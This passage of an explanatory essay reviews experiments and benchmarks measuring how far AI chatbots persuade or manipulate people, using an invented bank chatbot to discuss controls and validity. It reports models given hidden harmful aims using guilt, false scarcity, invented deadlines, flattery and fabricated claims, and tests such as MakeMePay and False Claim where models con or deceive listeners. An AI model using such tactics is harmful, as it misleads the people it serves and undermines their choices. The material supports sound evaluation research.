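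The same odds ratio for health was only 1.04, even though explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent). The odds ratio is much higher in finance because the cards strengthened just 17 per cent of beliefs there, compared with 58 per cent in health.

King reports that the AI was least effective at harmfully manipulating people on health topics. This is true relative to the cards, but Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they appeared as reviews from a focus group. Gemini may also have been worse at discussing health. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 for health and 4.3 for policy, and found it more repetitive on health. The researchers suggest its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

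The differences between countries are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. They take this as a reason to test AI manipulation separately in each country. But this comparison pooled people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read cards, so it shows that the countries differed in how often people changed their beliefs or acted, but not whether they differed in how much more Gemini influenced people than the cards did. The tasks also differed between countries. Participants in India considered farm subsidies, for instance, while those in the US considered public broadcasting.

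Even where Gemini clearly beat the cards, the difference combines honest and manipulative influence. Explicit steering flipped 49 per cent of opposing beliefs about policy and the cards flipped 31 per cent, but most of that 18-point advantage also appeared when Gemini had no instruction to manipulate. Unlike the cards, Gemini could answer questions, explain unfamiliar terms and respond to objections. The cues it used without instructions may also have helped, and the experiments can't separate these influences.

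No human participants talked to an even-handed AI, which would have helped as a comparison. Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of the model that simply helped people decide, but only in simulated conversations, where the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9 per cent of replies. That figure is a useful baseline for the model's propensity to manipulate, but it doesn't measure how many real people would have changed their minds after a balanced conversation.

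The study also did not measure how participants processed the messages. The researchers did not ask what participants had thought about during the conversation, test what they remembered or vary the quality of the arguments. Participants in the policy experiments did rate Gemini's helpfulness afterwards, giving it 4.24 out of 5 under explicit steering and 4.25 under non-explicit steering, so they apparently did not find the manipulative version less useful.

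Participants also had to stay in the browser window throughout, so that they would not discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. This restriction would have made it harder for them to check Gemini's claims, whereas a real customer who doubts what the bank's chatbot tells her can look up the fund.

### Neutral assistants and hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included an assistant that was meant to help. The 233 participants each made three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one option that best suited the person described and three that would harm them. For example, one harmful type of product was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the person's budget.

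Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden aim to promote one of the harmful options. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology and social science. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which participants switched.

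| | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases: to a harmful option** | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| **Purchases: to the best option** | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| **Emotional: to a harmful option** | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| **Emotional: to the best option** | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

(These figures come from the paper's results section. For harmful purchases, its abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the manipulative one.)

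Sabour and colleagues used a neutral agent as a baseline and found that 28.3 per cent of people switched to a harmful purchase after an ordinary conversation, which is surprisingly high. They suggest that biases in GPT-4o may have influenced people even when it had no hidden aim. Some participants may also have changed their ratings simply because they had thought about the options for longer.

The neutral agent was trying to benefit participants, and many of them switched to the best option. The 33-point difference in harmful purchases therefore probably combines the damage one agent did with the protection the other provided. A group that talked about something unrelated would help separate these two effects. The experiment also lacked an agent that honestly argued for the harmful option. Some people might have chosen the subscription after an accurate account of its low initial price.

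The list of strategies made no detectable difference, which Sabour and colleagues interpret as evidence that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm. But the manipulative agent was also given a scoring scheme, with 100 points for the hidden option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one, and told to consider weaknesses associated with the participant's personality. The researchers report tactics only for the strategy-enhanced agent, so the manipulative agent may have used many of the same ones without a list. In that case, the two agents' similar success would not be evidence of a gap between propensity and efficacy.

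The strategies may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In their comments on the purchase conversations, 28.9 per cent of participants who talked to the strategy-enhanced agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the manipulative agent and none for the neutral one. Nobody had asked them about this directly, so others may have noticed without mentioning it. Each group had about 40 people, so the difference between the two manipulative agents is uncertain.

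Shen and colleagues separated a chatbot's methods from its aims in a larger experiment. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with GPT-4o. In four conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and pursued it with or without the participant's personal details. Before each reply it received three randomly chosen tactics, such as guilt or false scarcity, and could use one or none. In two further conditions GPT-4o gave balanced pros and cons, again with or without personal details.

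Participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 57 per cent.

The balanced assistants provide the baseline that Akbulut and colleagues lacked, and the beneficial aim shows how the same tactics affect people when used for a good purpose. An evaluator could use a similar design to check whether a chatbot's guilt appeals are as powerful when they encourage customers to build emergency savings as when they sell the fund. However, Shen and colleagues did not test a chatbot that argued openly for the harmful belief, so the effect of the harmful aim includes any persuasive reasons GPT-4o gave as well as its tactics.

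In the same study, GPT-4o scored every conversation using prompts from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores were almost unrelated to the size of participants' belief changes, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137.

This was a rather hard test for the detectors because it counted changes in either direction, so a participant who reacted against a guilt appeal by 20 points counted the same as one who gave in by 20. It also included the neutral conversations, in which people may have changed their minds for good reasons. A detector could identify manipulation perfectly and still fail to predict those changes.

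Language models were not much better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each participant's final rating directly. GPT-4o's predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones, but they were wrong by an average of 14.3 points. The real changes averaged 15.7 points in size, so predicting that nobody would change would have been only 1.4 points worse on average. An evaluator therefore can't yet replace participants with a model that reads the transcripts.

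### Choosing a control for the bank's chatbot

The choice of control condition can completely change the bank's result. Suppose customers rate the fund 55 on average after talking to the chatbot that presses them. This average and the others below are invented.

| Control condition | Average rating | Pressing chatbot's advantage | What the advantage includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat about something else** | 41 | 14 | Facts about the fund, the recommendation and the pressure |
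| **One-sided leaflet** | 48 | 7 | The pressure, and anything else a conversation adds to a leaflet |
| **Even-handed chatbot** | 45 | 10 | The recommendation and the pressure |
| **Plain chatbot** | 55 | 0 | The pressure |

An evaluator could truthfully report that the chatbot had an effect of 14, 10, 7 or 0 points, depending on the comparison. The comparison with the plain chatbot is the most relevant to manipulation, if both chatbots give customers the same facts and recommend the fund equally clearly. Non-explicit steering provided roughly this comparison in the Google DeepMind study, but Gemini was free to use manipulative cues there and sometimes did. The bank's evaluator should therefore instruct the plain chatbot not to use manipulative cues and check its transcripts for them.

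The evaluator should also keep at least one of the other controls. If users of the plain and pressing chatbots both finish at 55, the evaluator can tell whether either chatbot influenced them only by comparing them with people who had an unrelated chat or used an even-handed chatbot.

Even the zero in the last row would not prove that the pressure had no effect. The deadline might have hurried some customers into the fund while annoying others who would otherwise have joined. It might also have persuaded customers whom the low charges would otherwise have convinced. The average would then be the same, but fewer customers would have joined because of the fund's merits. To detect this, the evaluator would need to combine the plain control with strong and weak arguments, as described earlier.

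### Finding an argument convincing without changing one's mind

Evaluators also have to decide which changes in people to measure. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to point out that people may find an argument compelling but keep their original position, or report that it influenced them without acting on it.

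In one study, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Ratings of conviction mostly stayed close to their starting level, while ratings of opinion change varied more.

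This pattern supports the distinction, but it isn't strong evidence that the conversations didn't change people's convictions. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the study could not detect any change that conversation had caused. The website also offered them ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have made them more sceptical than usual. Because the study had no comparison group without AI, the researchers could not tell how much people's answers would have varied from week to week anyway.

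Carrillo and colleagues also found that people with a higher need for cognition tended to report more change in their opinions, as did people who trusted AI more. If the models had worked mainly by bypassing people's reasoning, those who enjoy thinking might have reported less change. But such people may be more willing to say that a conversation made them reconsider, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the arguments to test whether participants had weighed them.

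For the bank, the evaluator should record customers' ratings before the first conversation, and then measure separately how convincing they find the chatbot, what they think of the fund and whether they join. Asking only how convincing the chatbot was could mislead the evaluator, because one customer may say its case was excellent and still keep her money in a savings account, while Dev may find the case poor and join out of embarrassment.

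## Scoring influence by where it leads people

Measures of belief change treat every move towards the bank's fund alike, whether or not the customer ends up knowing more about it. An evaluator could instead ask whether people finish the conversation with truer or better-informed views, and leave aside how they got there. Where the truth is a number, the score is simple:

improvement = |belief before − truth| − |belief after − truth|

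Suppose the customer who saw only the fund's three good years had earlier guessed that it earned 3 per cent a year after charges. She now believes it earns 6.5 per cent, but over five years it lost 1.1 per cent a year. Her error has grown from 4.1 percentage points to 7.6, so her improvement is −3.5.

This standard correctly scores the two cases in the earlier two-by-two table that a measure of elaboration gets wrong. It counts against the chatbot that misled a careful customer, but not the competent doctor whose patient took the right tablets without reading the trials. It also works whether persuasion happens through one process or two.

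### Persuading people with facts

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of the 466,769 factual claims the models made. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

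Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversation was also more persuasive than a written message, by roughly 3 points or more, unlike in the smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

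About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, and one method that improved accuracy did not make them significantly more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one** | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| **Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade best** | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
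| **Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people** | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

(The last two rows are for open models that the researchers trained themselves.)

The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. A participant who believed everything would therefore have picked up roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false. Whether that person is better informed depends on which claims matter to the issue, which the accuracy percentage doesn't measure. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the models' claims but didn't measure what participants believed about the facts afterwards.

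The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims. Perhaps models pushed to produce more facts run out of accurate ones.

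In the newsletter post *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) takes the findings as good news for human rationality, since evidence and argument worked better than psychological tricks. But Stafford likens the loss of accuracy to "bullshit", meaning deciding what to say by how it sounds, regardless of whether it is true.

These conversations are the hardest case for a criterion based on two routes to persuasion, because the messages seem ideal for the central route. Someone coding them for guilt or false urgency might find neither. An experiment with strong and weak arguments might also miss the false claims, because they can pass the pretest as strong arguments, just as the fund's selective record could. A chatbot could then score very well for engaging people's reasoning while more than a third of its factual claims were false.

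### Whether the number of claims works as a cue

It is also possible that people barely weighed the claims and were impressed by how many there were. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of the model includes the number of arguments among the peripheral cues. In a 1984 experiment of theirs, which Wood and colleagues cite, people who were apparently following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

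A Japanese summary of that experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), reports that participants read arguments for a graduation exam that would begin either the next year or in ten years. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected attitudes but their quality did not. When it would begin the next year, quality mattered, and adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive while adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

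The number of arguments in a message doesn't always act as a cue for people who have little reason to think about it, since it made no difference to the uninvolved students in Chaiken's first experiment.

Newer evidence on AI strengthens the link between claims and persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and persuaded people more than any group of humans did. When the researchers restricted the AI to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. The restriction also changed the number of words and the waiting time, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims.

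Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were poor at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so an evaluator shouldn't measure knowledge by how much people feel they have learned.

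People can think hard about a false statistic, so this does not show that nobody weighed the claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. Each claim may persuade people a little, a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

How long the effects lasted is also weak evidence that the AI didn't rely more on a cue than the human persuaders did. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect. Petty and Cacioppo predict that changes based on a cue fade faster, but their prediction concerns attitudes that initially changed by the same amount. The later estimates are also uncertain by about 1.5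 points either way.

An experiment could settle this by separately varying the number of claims, their quality and people's attention. The bank's evaluator could describe an invented fund with 5 or 25 claims, all rated strong or all rated weak in a pretest. Half the customers would count tones as they read. The claims should be about equally long, and customers should have the same amount of time to read each one.

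| Change to the message | If the number is a cue | If customers weigh the claims |
|---|---|---|
| **25 strong claims instead of 5** | Ratings rise, most of all among distracted customers | Ratings rise, most of all among attentive customers |
| **25 weak claims instead of 5** | Ratings rise, most of all among distracted customers | Attentive customers' ratings stay the same or fall |

The weak claims distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that more strong claims will help. The result might well be mixed, with distracted customers counting the claims and attentive ones weighing them. The evaluator could also test whether long lists work by including one well-chosen argument. Customers would say beforehand what they want from a fund, then some would read a single claim about that and others would read the same claim with 24 more. If the extra claims added little, the long list's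 effect probably came mostly from the single claim.

The question is becoming more urgent as models supply more facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model with the same persuasion instructions made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The change of model is the most obvious explanation for the increase, though nobody compared the two models under controlled conditions.

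### A quiz with known answers

Few political questions have an agreed answer, so researchers often use quizzes to test whether persuasion leads people towards the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer.

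Claude persuaded more people than the humans did, both towards correct answers and towards wrong ones. Quiz takers chose the answer it promoted 89 per cent of the time when that answer was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 85 and 35 per cent for human persuaders. In a follow-up study, the researchers tested DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with finance and conspiracy questions. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

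| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argued for the correct answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| **DeepSeek v3** | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and its truthful ones raised it by 12.2, but the truthful ones had more effect relative to the room for change. People who worked alone already got 70.2 per cent right, which left at most 29.8 points to gain. Truthful Claude eliminated about 41 per cent of the errors people would have made alone (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while misleading Claude spoiled about 22 per cent of the answers they would have got right (15.1 ÷ 70.2).

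DeepSeek beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is less reliable than Claude's because the human results came from the earlier study. The figures also don't show which model is more persuasive, because the two were tested on different people and partly different questions.

The experiment also shows that a single accuracy score can hide a lot of influence. Claude's quiz takers got about 68.8 per cent right on average across truthful and misleading questions, almost the same as people working alone. An evaluator who reported only that average would conclude that Claude had hardly affected anyone. The bank should therefore report separately how its chatbot changes beliefs that favour the fund and beliefs that count against it.

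Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude may have persuaded people partly by using words such as "absolutely" and "completely". If so, some of the improvement in accuracy came from a confident manner that would have worked just as well for a wrong answer. The evidence is only a correlation, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than human persuaders did.

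With each question, quiz takers became 1.6 points less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, a drop of about 14 points by the tenth question. Their acceptance of its correct answers did not clearly fall. This offers some support for Stafford's expectation that people will stop trusting models that mislead them.

A later study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. Students answered difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment the adviser was GPT-4.5, and the final discussion covered a question the student was unsure about. GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded the student 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due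 to chance. Across four experiments, correct advice was more persuasive than incorrect advice only when people had been very confident of their original answer.

People learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they found out the correct answers. When they did, they accepted advice from consistently accurate models 67 per cent of the time and from consistently wrong ones 21 per cent of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the apparent preference for the wrong models was not reliable. The bank's customers are like the people who didn't find out, because it may take them years to discover how the fund performs, and even then they may blame the market.

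Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, and that people with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. This pattern fits a two-route account, and accuracy scores alone would not have revealed it. However, the advisers may have used the most flattery on people who were already changing their minds, so flattery may not explain the success.

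### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

When a question has no agreed answer, an evaluator can compare a chatbot's influence with that of a process people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls for this comparison. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then state their views again.

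Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had three quarters of them discuss a set of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The researchers asked the models to be discussion partners and did not tell them to persuade anyone.

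To compute the score, the researchers compared the average change in opinion on each proposal after the chatbot conversations with the average change on the same proposal in the Deliberative Poll. The two sets of changes had a statistically significant correlation, both for the political proposals and for those about chatbots. There was no detectable correlation among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the proposals was probably responsible for the correlations.

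A correlation leaves out some things an evaluator would want to know. In this invented example, people rate four proposals from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Change in the Deliberative Poll | Change with chatbot A | Change with chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| **2** | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| **3** | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| **4** | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

For both chatbots, the changes in people's opinions have a correlation of 1 with the changes in the poll. But chatbot B makes people more favourable to every proposal, including the two that people liked less after deliberating. The evaluator should therefore also report how often a chatbot's changes go in the same direction as the poll's, and how far apart the two sets of changes are.

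The Deliberative Polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on average, but the real conversations with chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion. This may be because they really are similar, but the experiment included no model instructed to mislead or pressure people, so it can't show whether a manipulative chatbot would score lower. It might not, because a chatbot that invented a flood to win support for emissions targets could shift opinion in the same direction as an honest briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar changes, and they advise against training models to raise their scores.

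A chatbot that disagrees with a poll isn't always at fault. It may know something the briefing materials left out, or the facts may have changed. The researchers excluded immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They also concede that somebody has to choose the briefing materials and that no choice is entirely neutral.

### Right answers by bad means

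For the bank, an accuracy standard works best on questions such as what the fund charges, how it has performed and whether the offer closes tonight. The evaluator should write these questions before reading the chatbot's messages, and include some about facts that count against the fund. Otherwise customers could get full marks for knowing the charges without learning about the two bad years.

Whether a customer should join is harder to score, because it depends on what she wants. Two people who know the same facts may reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, or about whether to invest in oil companies. The evaluator could ask customers about their needs beforehand, have independent advisers judge which product suits each of them, and count how many choose the product the advisers picked for them. But a conversation can change what people want. If a customer says she can't afford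 to lose money, then decides after talking to the chatbot that she can, the advisers' judgement may be out of date, or the chatbot may have talked her out of a sensible precaution.

The bank could also hold a small Deliberative Poll of its own. Suppose a panel of customers studies the fund's full record, questions advisers who disagree about it, and raises its average rating from 40 to 43. Customers' ratings rose from 40 to 55 with both the plain and the pressing chatbot, so both would appear to have oversold the fund by 12 points. If the panel had instead finished at 55, both chatbots would have passed this test, even though the pressing one invented a deadline and appealed to parents' guilt.

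Questions about particular facts would expose the false deadline, but the guilt need not involve any false belief. People can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues reproduce, a human adviser convinced a participant of the correct answer using mistaken reasoning. The participant would have gained a mark for accuracy despite learning something false.

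Scoring influence by where it leads people becomes more dangerous if developers train models to improve the score. If a model is rewarded only for getting people to the approved answer, training doesn't favor explanations over threats, and whoever approves the answers gains a good deal of power over what people think. Evaluators can reduce the risk by counting bad methods against a model even when the outcome is good. For example, a bank whose chatbot pressures customers with an invented deadline should have to report the deadline even if the customers end up in a suitable fund.

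## Judging whether a published score measures manipulation

Most people who rely on a manipulation score did not run the test behind it. The bank's managers, for instance, may have to choose between two models for their chatbot using "persuasion" scores published by the developers. If one model scores half as high as the other, the managers need to know whether a different test would have ranked the two the same way. They also need to know whether the lower score is due to the model being bad at manipulating people or refusing to try.

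### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them all on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, two leading models of 2026. No people took part, and GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in seven of the tests. GPT-4o was the judge in three.

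| Test | The model's task | What the score measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjective Opinion** | Win support for a social or political claim | Change in the listener's rating | 0.90 |
| **Rationale** | Justify choosing one argument over another | Wins against a justification by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| **Reduce Meat** | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | 0.63 |
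| **Rewrite Text** | Make a text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| **Benign Request** | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | A judge's rating of effectiveness | 0.50 |
| **MakeMeSay** | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| **MakeMePay** | Con the listener into donating | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
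| **False Claim** | Convince the listener of a falsehood | Share of false answers | −0.57 |
| **Mislead Debate** | Argue for a wrong answer in a group | Shift towards that answer | Not calculated |

The researchers class the first five as rational persuasion and the last four as manipulation. The distinction is not sharp, because Benign Request, which they adapted from PersuSafety, includes fifteen manipulative strategies that the model can use. The last column compares each ranking of the models with their combined results on two standard tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

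Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. To compare whole rankings, the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average across pairs of tests was 0.25, excluding Mislead Debate, which gave inconsistent results even when compared with itself. At 0.25, two tests would put a random pair of models in the same order about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

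Random error can make two tests disagree even if they measure the same thing. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for random error would raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.25 ÷ 0.9 = 0.28. When Dementaviciute and colleagues corrected each pair this way, the average correlation rose only to 0.29, so random error explains little of the disagreement.

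The tests' rankings were most similar for weak models, which mostly placed near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation between tests was 0.00. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but these are the models regulators worry about most.

### Unable or unwilling

Part of the disagreement between tests comes from refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every attempt at MakeMePay, so it came near the bottom on both, although it ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

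Models can also decline without saying so. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64 per cent of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A bank that chose GPT-5.6 Sol for its low score on this test would be getting a model that can deceive very well when it tries. (The 91 per cent may exaggerate its ability, because a model that declines most of these requests may accept mainly the ones with more believable falsehoods.)

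A score on such a test therefore mixes ability with willingness. Willingness matters most to the bank if only its own staff will write the chatbot's instructions. Ability matters more if a fraudster might get around the model's refusals. The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation by Kowal and colleagues scores only willingness. Developers can measure ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training.

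Even apart from refusals, the tests may measure different things. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, while the three consistent tests of manipulation barely correlated with one another (0.03) or with the rational ones (0.06). But the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping only eight tests, and after a correction for that, chance could easily have produced a split this large.

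Some of the agreement that does exist between scores reflects general capability. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56, which fell to −0.01 once the researchers controlled for capability. Much of the agreement between these two scores comes from more capable models doing better on both, so a developer who reported both would have less evidence about persuasion than two scores suggest.

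### Why checking a test against people isn't enough

When a developer validates a test against human judgement, the result applies only to that test's task. In Rationale, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones 77 per cent of the time (kappa 0.62), so it is a reasonable substitute for people who compare two written justifications. But a model that writes good justifications may not be able to talk people out of their money. Two tests can each match human judgement on their own task and still rank models differently, because the tasks require different abilities.

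According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, researchers have validated only some automated tests against people. Agreement with people is strong for tests that score arguments but mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour, which are closer to what the bank wants to know.

Human judgements also depend on the question asked. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 22 human and AI debaters in two ways. In 9,702 comparisons, people rated the nine AI versions as the most persuasive. The AI versions ranked substantially lower when a formal system tracked each side's commitments to decide who had won on logic. A judge model that perfectly reproduced people's ratings would reward the AI debaters' style along with any reasoning, and neither ranking would identify which of them had manipulated anyone.

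Experiments on people don't provide a single correct ranking either. Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02), but about three quarters of the variation between results was due to more than chance. The model, the form of the conversation and the topic together appeared to explain 82 per cent of the differences between studies. That figure could easily be too high, because it is based on only 12 results.

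### Convergent and discriminant validity

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts two checks from the social sciences that don't require a perfect test for comparison. Both concern construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named after. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different things. A manipulation score should therefore agree more closely with other manipulation scores than with scores for honest persuasion or general capability.

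Suppose two companies offer the bank new manipulation tests, A and B. The bank tries both on five chatbots that have already taken an older manipulation test and a test of honest persuasion. In these invented results, 1 is the highest score.

| Chatbot | Older manipulation test | Honest persuasion test | New test A | New test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Second** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
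| **Third** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Fourth** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Fifth** | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Test A correlates at 0.9 with the older manipulation test and at 0.2 with the test of honest persuasion. For test B, the figures are reversed. If the bank relied on test B, it would reject the fifth chatbot, which explains things well and manipulates least, and might choose the fourth, which is merely unconvincing.

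In practice the bank would need more chatbots, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1 ÷ √(number of chatbots − 1), which is 0.5 for five chatbots and 0.27 for fifteen. The bank should also expect some correlation between manipulation and honest persuasion, since both require a chatbot to understand what people want.

Agreement doesn't prove a test is valid, because two tests can share a mistake. If test A and the older test used the same judge, and the judge counted every mention of a date as false urgency, the tests would agree about chatbots that mention dates. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that some correlated more strongly with others in the same format than with others on the same subject, and that benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer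 to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) compared tests of manipulation only with one another to see whether their results agreed. They put six models in simulated settings that included a debate, a sale and a game about sharing resources. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between the rankings of the models was 0.055. One model ranked highest for manipulation in the debate and lowest in the sale.

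Zaman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but their measures differ too much to support that conclusion. In the debate, they measured efficacy by how far jurors' beliefs moved. In the sale, they measured propensity by counting false and misleading answers. In the sharing game, they measured how little a model contributed, which may just be selfishness. The correlations are also imprecise, because with six models each has a standard error of about 0.45. Still, a score from any one of these settings can't be taken as a measure of manipulation in general.

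In their sales experiment, a buyer asked the model five factual questions about a product, and the researchers checked the answers against its specifications. Product quality affected the rate of misleading answers about three times as much as whether the instructions prohibited or permitted manipulation. This suggests that the bank should test its chatbot on a bad fund as well as a good one, because a chatbot can usually promote a good one truthfully.

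### Five questions to ask about a score

A reader who can't run such comparisons can still learn a lot from how a test works, by asking:

1. What is scored: tactics, attempts, beliefs or actions?
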